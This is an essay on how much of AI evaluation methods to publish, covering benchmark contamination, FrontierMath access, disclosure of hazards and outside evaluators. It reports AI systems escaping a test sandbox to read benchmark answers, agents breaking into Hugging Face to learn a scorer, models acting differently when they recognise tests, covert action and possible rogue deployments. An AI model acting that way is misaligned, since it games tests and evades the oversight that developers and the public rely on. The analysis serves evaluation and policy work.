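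Published answers can also spoil a test when the model hasn't trained on them. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), a model from Moonshot AI reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and read the benchmark's published answers. Either isolating the test environment better or keeping the answers unpublished would have prevented this.

### Tuning to a known test

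A developer that never trains on a test's questions can still train on thousands of others like them. One sign of this is a high score that falls when the details of the tasks change. To make a benchmark called MaxxBench, Lo and Lo altered 89 programming tasks from an existing test, DeepSWE, for example by requiring lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a replication in which Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the altered ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

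DeepSWE's designers wrote its tasks from scratch and kept the solutions out of the public projects they concern, according to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark. If tuning caused the drops, those precautions against contamination did not prevent it. But the altered tasks may just be harder, since an unusual requirement is one more thing to get wrong. Giving both versions to human programmers would show how much of the drop comes from this added difficulty.

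The best argument against publishing a method is that a good description gives developers what they need to tune a model to the test, namely the kind of tasks it contains and how the evaluator grades them. Training on imitations of the laboratory questions might also make a rival's model better at real laboratory work, in which case the model would deserve some of its higher score. In the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, though, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. Some of those comparisons were weak, because Olmo scored close to chance on the benchmark they paired with MuSR.

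However, most safety tests in system cards are the developer's own or ones it can run as often as it likes. The developer already knows how they work, so hiding the method from the public doesn't stop it from tuning a model to them. As nostalgebraist pointed out, the Claude 4 system card says that Anthropic used results from the same tests to guide further training. Secrecy prevents such tuning only when someone else keeps the method secret from the developer.

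Publishing a test can even help expose tuning. Lo and Lo could alter the DeepSWE tasks because they had the originals. If a test and its method are both secret, outsiders have no familiar version to compare with a new one.

### When a model recognises a test

Fortune (2025) reported in October that, according to its system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when someone was testing it. The researcher Tim Hua, summarising the same assessment, wrote that Anthropic had found that the model became increasingly aware of evaluations during training. Signs of such awareness in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that the problem persists.

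These findings do not show that the models had read about the tests, because a model can often guess from the situation itself that it is being tested. For example, an inbox with six emails, one of which reveals an executive's secret, doesn't look much like a real one. Testers can reduce that clue by making the scene more realistic, whether or not they publish their method. A published description could still give models another clue if it ended up in their training data.

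Propensity tests are more at risk than capability tests if a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that recognises a hard chemistry question as a test still has to know the chemistry to answer correctly, although it could deliberately do badly. A test of whether a model will disable its own monitoring is of little use if the model realises that the monitoring is part of the test.

What the model has recognised also matters. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* distinguishes a model that thinks about what a grader will reward from one that suspects its alignment is being tested. Apollo had found that GPT-5 was less likely to act covertly in runs where it suspected an alignment test. It then adopted a stricter definition of deception for one coding task, and the rate of covert action on that task fell from 57% to 2.1%. This weakened the link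 between suspicion and good behaviour. Readers could not have judged the strength of the link without knowing the definition.

In capability tests, a model may remember how a task is graded. *Benchleaking* looked for this on Terminal-Bench, where models work at a command line and hidden tests check the result. While solving the tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned hidden requirements on 9 of 63, compared with one for the earlier Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, the model included the ranges of the four voices, which the hidden tests checked but the instructions didn't mention.

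A music student might guess those ranges, so that example is weaker than it looks. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker has better evidence. They edited a task so that its instructions contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 still followed that rule. An ordinary description of the method would not reveal rules this specific. Such rules belong with the test items and grading code at level 4.

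Keeping the scoring secret has not always protected a test either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked. OpenAI had not published that detail, although the benchmark's paper was public. Publishing the scoring code would have removed that motive but might also have made cheating easier.

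### FrontierMath and who had seen the problems

The usual compromise is a held-out test, where the evaluator publishes the method but keeps the questions secret. A 2025 dispute over FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI, showed that whether this works depends on who has already seen the questions.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI presented its o3 model and advertised a score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder cites a forum post saying they were not told about OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement.

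Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to their statements and solutions. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions, so it could not yet use them to check o3's score. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept to it.

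Later results gave some reassurance. By October 2025, FrontierMath had a harder section called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had access to 28 of the section's 48 unpublished problems and Epoch held back the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the 20. That is 25% of the problems OpenAI could not see, compared with 11% of those it could. One would expect the opposite if OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see. With so few problems, this doesn't rule out a small advantage from having access.

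An evaluator who calls a test "held out" should therefore say who has not seen it. When o3 was announced, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, but its rivals and the public did not. Such a test can be worse for comparing companies than a public one, which every developer has an equal chance to misuse.

It is also difficult to keep the questions entirely from a developer. Evaluators usually test a closed model on its developer's computers, so they have to send the developer the questions. They can keep the answers to themselves, but the developer could save the questions and pay mathematicians to solve them. The developer needs to promise in writing what it will keep and how it will use it, and that promise should be public.

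Keeping test questions secret also hides mistakes in them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month, some 19 months after announcing the benchmark, Epoch released a new version to address errors in 42% of the problems. Few outsiders could have found those errors because most of the problems were secret. But publishing questions doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified had been public for a year and a half when OpenAI reported its faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

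Epoch AI has shown that an evaluator can keep most of a test's problems private and publish nearly everything else about it. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the limit of a million tokens, the list of software the model can use and a link to the code. Only 12 of the 338 problems are public, with records of how models attempted them. Readers can use these details to judge whether the token limit was generous and the instructions were clear.

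### How many questions to hold back

In a small test, ISED's check of comparing a model's scores on the published and the secret questions will miss most contamination. Suppose the developer in the laboratory example publishes 75 of its 150 questions. For a model that gets about half of them right, the margin of error on the difference between the two parts is

1.96 × √(0.25/75 + 0.25/75) ≈ 0.16

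or 16 points either way. Contamination that raised the score on the published part by ten points would probably pass unnoticed. For a ten-point gap to exceed the margin of error, each part would need nearly 200 questions.

The comparison can fail even with thousands of questions. In the MuSR experiment, training on duplicates of one half raised the scores on both halves equally. An evaluator comparing the halves would have found no gap and might have concluded that both scores were sound. Using secret questions that differ in kind from the published ones is safer, though a difference in difficulty could then explain some of the gap between the scores.

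### Fresh questions, delayed release and markers

A model has normally finished its training by the time its developer releases it, so publishing the test questions that day can't contaminate the results in the system card and can only spoil the test for later models. A developer could therefore publish each test when it retires it and write a new one for the next model. To keep the scores comparable, it would have to run its older models on the new questions too. The main objection is the expense, since experts have to write every new set. Some biological questions would also be too dangerous to publish at any time.

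For each round of the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute new problems that they have solved in their own research but never published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems and thirty expert referees graded 39 submissions. Seven of the problems received at least one passing grade. Using unpublished problems protects well against contamination, but ten are too few to separate systems of similar ability, and experts have to grade the answers of every new system.

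Adamczewski and Bloom took another approach, which lets them publish the questions as well as the method. Their benchmark consists of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026, so there were no answers to leak. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In the first runs, with a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four models solved none.

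This protection weakens as people and AI systems solve the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch plans to leave out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the rest. The method suits mathematics because a computer can check an answer that nobody knew beforehand, but there is no equivalent for testing whether a model will lie to its user.

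The easiest remedy is for evaluators to mark their test files with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the files in their training data and remove them. OpenAI advises developers to filter strictly for these strings. It also suggests that people who publish benchmarks protect them with a password, which keeps out programs that collect text from the web but barely inconveniences human readers.

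Neither measure controls what happens to copies. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, forums and datasets. Someone who discusses a question in a forum is unlikely to copy the canary string too. Even a benchmark with restricted access can reach a model indirectly, for instance if the developer trains the model on the outputs of another model that has seen the questions. Markers and passwords therefore help developers who want to avoid contamination, but they don't stop a developer from training on the questions to raise its score.

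### Which parts can be public

A model or its developer could use some details of a method to get a better result without the model being more capable or better behaved. Some parts of a method would help them do this much more than others.

| Part of the method | Safe to publish while the test is in use? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, number of questions and attempts, token budget, comparison group, statistical analysis | Yes | None of it helps a model answer a question |
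| General prompt and scaffold | Usually | Epoch does this for FrontierMath without revealing the problems |
| Kinds of task and general grading rules | Usually, with some risk of tuning | Readers need them to know what the score measures |
| Exact grading tests, answers and most questions | No, unless nobody knows the answers yet | A model can memorise them or look them up |
| Full transcripts | Only for published questions | They usually contain the questions and often the answers |
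| The exact scenes in a propensity test | No | A model that knows the scene may behave better than usual |

The first row includes several of the details that Reed and colleagues could not find in 2025 system cards. Contamination is not a good reason to omit them. It is a better reason to withhold example questions, but a developer could easily print one or two and then drop them from the test.

Propensity tests are the hardest case. A developer can probably report that it gave a model 200 chances to disable its monitoring, and how often the model did so, without weakening the test much. Reading the script of each scene would help a model more. But developers choose their own training data, so a developer can filter its system card out of its next model's data, along with any copies and discussions of the card that it finds. It can't make its rivals do the same, but the tests are mainly meant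 for its own models.

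## Whether publication helps attackers and rivals, or discourages testing

Even when publishing a method wouldn't spoil the test, a developer might have other reasons not to publish it. A report on a test for dangerous skills could teach those skills to an attacker or show a competitor how to improve its own models. A developer might also avoid running tests whose results it would have to publish. These are good reasons to keep some information private, but not to hide how many attempts a model had or whether its safeguards were on.

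### What an attacker could learn

The objection that publication helps attackers holds only if a report contains something useful that they don't already know and could use before anyone fixed the problem. It also fails if the developer can remove the dangerous part without making the finding meaningless.

If the 150 laboratory questions in the earlier example were about a dangerous virus instead of ordinary protocols, the full set would work as a troubleshooting guide, because each question describes a plausible mistake and each answer explains how to correct it. Publishing only the 44% score would not help anyone grow the virus. The risk of publishing cyber tests also depends on what they contain. The flaws in a capture-the-flag exercise usually exist only in programs written for the exercise, but if a model finds a new flaw in real software, its transcript describes an attack that works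 until somebody repairs the software.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts the parts of a biological test by how hazardous they would be to publish. The Forum worries about information hazards, where the facts in a report help someone do harm, and attention hazards, where the report gives someone the idea of doing harm. The last column of the table below suggests what a developer could tell the public about each part.

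| Part of the report | Who should normally see it, according to the Forum | What an attacker could gain | What the public could be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main scores, kind of test, participants, limitations | The public | Mostly the knowledge that a model can help | All of it |
| An example question | The public, without hazardous details | The name of an organism or a missing step | A redacted question, or a harmless one of similar difficulty |
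| The full threat model (how a model's help could lead to harm) | Trusted experts, governments and other developers | A plan, including the steps that usually fail | The general kind of harm and the skill tested |
| Detailed elicitation methods | Trusted experts, governments and other developers | A way to get more dangerous help from a model | Tools, number of attempts, token budget and any extra training |
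| A specific weakness in a model | The developer and others who need to act on it | A working way to exploit the model | The details, if a fix has made them harmless |
| Private question sets | The developer, evaluators and security agencies | Possibly a manual | The number, format and origin of the questions |

Attackers can already find some of this information. The Frontier Model Forum recommends full reporting of methods and results for public benchmarks, which anyone can look up. A developer that tested its model with Claude Code reveals no secret technique by saying so, because Claude Code is already on sale. The Forum gives no example of anyone using a published evaluation to cause harm, but this is only slightly reassuring, because attackers rarely say what they have read and the Forum deliberately errs on the side of caution.

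Elicitation methods are the hardest to classify as safe or sensitive to share. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous abilities as of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but there was too little agreement to recommend it. As a compromise, the Forum suggests developers could publish the hours they spent on elicitation or general principles such as the use of tools.

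Readers learn too little from the number of hours testers worked. Nobody could have predicted from that number how much Claude Code would raise Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. Readers need to know at least what kind of scaffold the testers used, how many attempts and tokens they allowed, and whether they trained the model further. An attacker could not learn how to get round a safeguard from these details, but might from the exact wording of a successful prompt.

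Leaving out some details would make a finding impossible to interpret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that fails to answer dangerous questions. An evaluator who can read the developer's standing instructions to the model can tell whether the model lacked the ability to answer or was following a safety rule. Developers can withhold those instructions from a public report, but they must state whether the instructions restricted the model during the test.

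Some experts told the Frontier Model Forum that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This is sensible because readers need the method most when a model has failed to show the ability. A description of failed attempts to get help with a weapon is also of limited use to an attacker, though the same technique might work on a later, stronger model. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum would let developers withhold most of the potentially harmful detail, and readers lose less in that case.

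If a rule for what to publish depends on the test result, attackers can learn from what a developer leaves out. For example, if a developer usually prints an example task and omits it only when the result is alarming, attackers can infer the alarming result from the omission. A developer could avoid this by deciding before the test which details it will publish.

### Dangerous findings and fixes that never come

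Sometimes publishing an evaluation's findings is itself risky. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with little relevant training to perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. The researchers acknowledged that publishing this might encourage someone to try something dangerous, but they did so because they believed hiding the result would leave governments and biosecurity experts unprepared.

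Developers have mostly chosen to disclose that their models may be dangerous, as OpenAI did when it announced GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. Once a company has done this, describing how it counted successes in its tests adds very little to the risk of drawing attackers' attention to the model.

In computer security, people who find a flaw in a program often tell the company that makes it, allow time for a fix, and then publish. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes a growing number of ways to coordinate disclosure, sometimes through a government body, though security researchers still face legal threats and damage to their reputations. It recommends a clear disclosure procedure for AI, where the terms of service of many prominent products forbid or discourage the research needed to find flaws.

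The Frontier Model Forum likewise suggests sharing a model's weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. That works for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded, because a method for getting round its safeguards will work just as well in a year. Waiting doesn't make biological instructions any safer either.

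The Forum's guidance covers only biology, and the Forum called its tiers preliminary. The Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to July 2026, includes no revised version and no equivalent for cyber tests. The Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* says that experts review the Forum's cyber publications for hazards before release, but it does not tell developers which details to withhold from their own reports.

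### What a competitor could learn

Developers can also object that evaluation reports would help rivals build stronger models. This objection is serious only if a report contains something useful that rivals don't already know, and if the harm outweighs the benefit of rivals learning better safety methods.

A full report could reveal a good deal to competitors. Scores for successive models show how fast a developer is improving, but competitors can test released models themselves, so these scores mainly reveal progress on models still in development. Scores at several token budgets show how much a model's performance improves when it uses more computing during a task. Scaffolds are the easiest to copy. For example, any competitor that reads that condensing the record of earlier work helped GPT-5.5 in simulated network attacks can try the same method. A competitor could also train its own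 model on published transcripts, though it could get far more text by paying to use the developer's model.

An ordinary evaluation report need not include a model's weights, architecture (the arrangement of its artificial neurons), training data or training method. A rival that copied a scaffold would still have to produce a model that could use it well, since even Claude Code did not help every model on CORE-Bench.

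The exception is a test for which the developer retrains the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The method then includes training data and techniques, which could help both attackers and competitors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that training data helps evaluators work out which dangerous abilities a model may have learned, but that sharing it increases risks to security and intellectual property.

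A developer with a valuable private scaffold could fully describe one test that uses a scaffold anyone can obtain, and report its best private score beside that result without explaining how it got the score. Readers could interpret the first result and see from the gap between the two how much the private scaffold mattered.

### Disclosing how developers use their own models

Rivals could learn more from reports about a developer's internal use of AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what such reports should contain. The proposal covers any model whose work shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, such as by producing training data or testing other models, even if the public can use it too. For four kinds of information, the paper sets out the benefits of disclosure, the risks and ways to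 reduce those risks.

| Information | Main benefit | Main risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including benchmark scores and the share of computing power used to run internal models | Outsiders can see how fast AI is taking over AI research | Rivals learn about research strategy or a coming model, and may speed up | Publish later or in summary, or report privately |
| Usage, including tasks and how long models work without human direction | Outsiders can see where an error or sabotage might spread | Rivals learn about private workflows and new uses for models | Describe tasks broadly in public and give details to trusted outsiders |
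| Safety measures, including monitoring and attempts to defeat it | Experts can find weaknesses | An attacker or a misaligned model learns how to evade monitoring | Redact public reports and share documents securely |
| Governance, including banned uses and who has access | Outsiders can judge how well the company manages risk | The company is embarrassed, or examines itself less closely | Allow confidential reviews |

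Charnock and colleagues think summaries and private channels can deal with most of the risks. They point out that developers already publish some of this information. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that its staff were on average four times as productive when using Mythos Preview.

Publishing a summary instead of the details helps less when the main fact alone would alarm a rival. If a company reveals that it has moved half its computing power to internal research, its competitors may rush to do the same even if they know nothing about the projects. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the company send such figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality instead. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of its progress, which suggests that the company considers this risk serious.

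If developers can't disclose everything on the list, the researchers suggest they start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor in its models, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- Which safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

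A rival that read the answers might learn how far behind it was, but not much about how to catch up. However, Charnock and colleagues argue for the proposal without having tested it with companies. They did not estimate what reporting would cost, and they acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to verify.

### Why safety methods are worth sharing with rivals

Rivals may also learn how to make their models safer, which benefits everyone. METR's staff have spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. With a colleague from Redwood Research, they also spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new weaknesses. A third company that knew the methods used could look for the same weaknesses in its own system.

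Some kinds of safety information are riskier to share than others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. A detailed account of a filter might give attackers a specific weakness to exploit, but an explanation of how a company trains a model to follow a set of principles generally does not.

Developers already exchange some of the riskier information privately. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to tell each other about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, reports that they have exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.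 They have also used the agreement to develop data for evaluations.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that companies may use shared information only for safety and security, including for designing evaluations. A company can't attach that condition to a public report. The Forum says this sharing has led to concrete improvements but doesn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell how large they were.

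This is better than the failed private exchanges that Cotra described, at least for a narrow set of threats. It doesn't replace publication, because university scientists and developers outside the group, such as xAI, learn nothing from it. The Forum hopes to add more companies. The members' willingness to share also suggests that companies needn't keep all their safety work from rivals. They evidently think the benefits can outweigh the competitive harm when they control who receives the information and how it is used.

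### Whether a duty to publish discourages testing

A developer that has to publish bad news may prefer not to look for it. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about companies' internal governance and attribute it to METR's work in 2025. In June of that year, METR had published its views on the subject in *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*

The objection that publication discourages testing depends on the assumptions that publishing a bad result would hurt the developer more than knowing about it would help, and that nobody can make the developer run a serious test or tell when it hasn't. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines this trade-off with a mathematical model of firms that can pay to learn how risky their products are.

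Here is a simple version with imaginary numbers. The average harm a product does to each customer is equally likely to be 0 or 12, and the firm doesn't know which unless it runs a test. Its profit before paying for any test is

(20 − h)² / 4

where h is the harm customers expect. Customers can't see whether a firm has tested its product, and testing costs some firms more than others.

If firms must publish every result, a silent firm hasn't tested, so customers expect the average harm of 6 from it. Suppose instead that firms may withhold results and that half of them test. Firms that find no harm say so. Of the silent firms, two-thirds haven't tested and one-third have found a harm of 12, so customers expect a harm of 8 from a silent firm.

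| | Must publish results | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | 49 | 36 |
| Profit after a good result | 100 | 100 |
| Profit after a bad result | 16 | 36 |
| Average profit with a test | 58 | 68 |
| Most the firm would pay for a test | 9 | 32 |

A firm for which the test costs 20 would run it if it could hide a bad result, but not if it had to publish one. Being able to hide a bad result accounts for 10 of the 23 points between 9 and 32. The other 13 arise because an untested firm earns less when customers suspect it might be hiding a bad result.

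Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better for society. Firms learn more when they may stay silent, but customers learn everything firms know when disclosure is compulsory. Shavell's earlier model, in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), favours compulsory disclosure by sellers, because voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information. Theory alone therefore can't show which rule is better for AI.

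Their model also differs from the AI case because its customers suffer the harm themselves, so they have good reason to avoid a firm that says nothing. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the AI system that helped the attacker, and the developer's customers may not care much whether it tested for that danger. Customers' suspicion would then put less pressure on a silent developer to test. In the model, the two disclosure rules would have the same effect if firms had to compensate everyone they harmed, whether or not they had been careless. But full compensation would be hard to arrange for a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

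### Requiring tests and showing how hard the developer looked

Governments can also require tests directly, as the EU's AI Act does for the most powerful models. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms look for risks, it should also make them publish the results. In practice, regulators know too little to regulate testing perfectly. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

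An AI developer could meet a similar rule by running the required cyber test with a poor scaffold and a small token budget. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists other ways to weaken an evaluation, such as giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, skipping relevant tests or leaving out key results. It describes these as possibilities for governments to guard against, without claiming that particular companies have done them.

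The objection that publication discourages testing applies more to publishing findings than to publishing methods. A developer that has to publish only its score can test half-heartedly and truthfully report a low one. If it must also publish the scaffold, the budget and the number of attempts, readers can see how little testing it did. It could still skip a test, but a rule could require it to list the serious risks it did not test for.

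### Evidence from other fields

There is little direct evidence from AI on whether developers test less when they have to publish. System cards grew much longer between 2025 and 2026, as California's disclosure law took effect, so the law has evidently not stopped developers from testing. But models also became more dangerous in that time, which may have led to more testing regardless of the law, and outsiders don't know which tests the companies decided not to run.

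The closest evidence comes from companies that have suffered cyberattacks. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. Breached companies often have lawyers run the investigation, because the law may then keep the findings from people who sue. The lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that this may prevent companies from learning from the attacks. Woods, Böhme and colleagues describe the same practices in *Lessons Lost*, but the two studies share three researchers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

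The incentive remains. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that courts have increasingly weakened the protection for investigators' reports. It still recommends having lawyers hire the investigators, and warns that sharing a report widely can make it harder to keep confidential.

Internal research can also be used against the company that paid for it. Meta began hiring social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its social network affected users. In *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, Vanian (2026) describes how such research became a liability in trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company shouldn't release its user research because people would misrepresent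 it.

These cases make the worry about AI developers believable, but they don't show how large the effect would be. The lawyers feared lawsuits over harm that had already happened, whereas most AI evaluations come before any harm. A 2005 study cited by Charnock and colleagues is also some evidence against the worry, because it found that employees tend to work better when they expect an audit.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping the materials from a breach investigation confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but requiring companies to disclose specific evidence and analysis. An AI law could similarly protect draft reports and internal arguments about a test while requiring developers to publish the test's purpose, procedure and result. Engineers could then write down their doubts without making them available to people who sue the company.

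Such a law would still depend on what the developer had found. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that the value of transparency is limited by the information developers have. It also recommends evaluations by third parties, who can look for dangers that a company has missed or would rather not find.

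## Whether trusted evaluators can stand in for the public

In 2026, trusted outsiders who examined developers' evidence in private gave readers information that was not in any system card, including that one developer had been less sure in private than in public. But readers had to take most of the evidence on trust.

Several leading developers have committed to working with outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay to embed evaluators in the company. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. According to Anthropic's account in October, signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.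 Each agreement has its own terms, and readers need to know them to judge how much to trust an evaluator's report.

### The terms of access

METR's two largest projects of 2026 had different terms. The first was a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote a public report on the whole industry. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

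In the second project, from 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

| | Pilot with four companies | Work at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main access | Each company's most capable internal models, with their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI | Internal data, interviews with staff and a private version of the company's risk report |
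| Could a company stop publication? | Not of the public report, but it could withdraw silently before approving any of its information | Not of the main conclusions |
| What could it redact? | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
| What did METR tell readers about redactions? | Only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on it |

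Companies' right to withdraw silently could have distorted the pilot's results. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would have seen results from only the other four, and the industry would have looked safer than it did with all five. A developer that tests 27 versions of a model and publishes one score creates the same problem. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

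In the pilot, companies removed several details that supported METR's main claims. METR did not mention these redactions individually because it thought its conclusions stood without the details, so readers could not assume that nothing had been removed where METR noted no redaction. At Anthropic, METR had a clear right to tell readers about redactions. This is an improvement because readers can treat a finding with more caution if they know it rests on hidden evidence.

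The terms can differ even between two projects at one company. Anthropic did have a veto over the review that METR's staff published in October.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations. It accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does use many free tokens from the companies, which are valuable because testing a model at a large budget is expensive. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

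Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports a different arrangement, in which Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Either share would average $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its six months.

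Under Anthropic's criteria, independent evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and an alarming report about a leading model could hurt that work. With pooled funding, several developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would choose the evaluators. An evaluator could then give a company bad news without risking its next contract.

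### The assessment of November 2026

METR published the results of its work at Anthropic on 5 November. It is the best test so far of what a trusted evaluator can tell the public.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate took about two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

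METR's access was deep but limited. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR saw performance data for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems. Much of the evidence was therefore Anthropic's own measurements. METR could question staff about them and reanalyse them, but that is not the same as rerunning the tests.

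METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement supporting this conclusion uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
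| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A multiple of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. A multiple of 1.1 would mean that the pace had barely changed. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed with the estimate.

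METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

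News coverage left out some of this uncertainty. In the one-sentence summary of its story, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without giving the range or mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks. Lorica points out that it is unclear how far the result applies to more complex real-world work.

### What readers could still check

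Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

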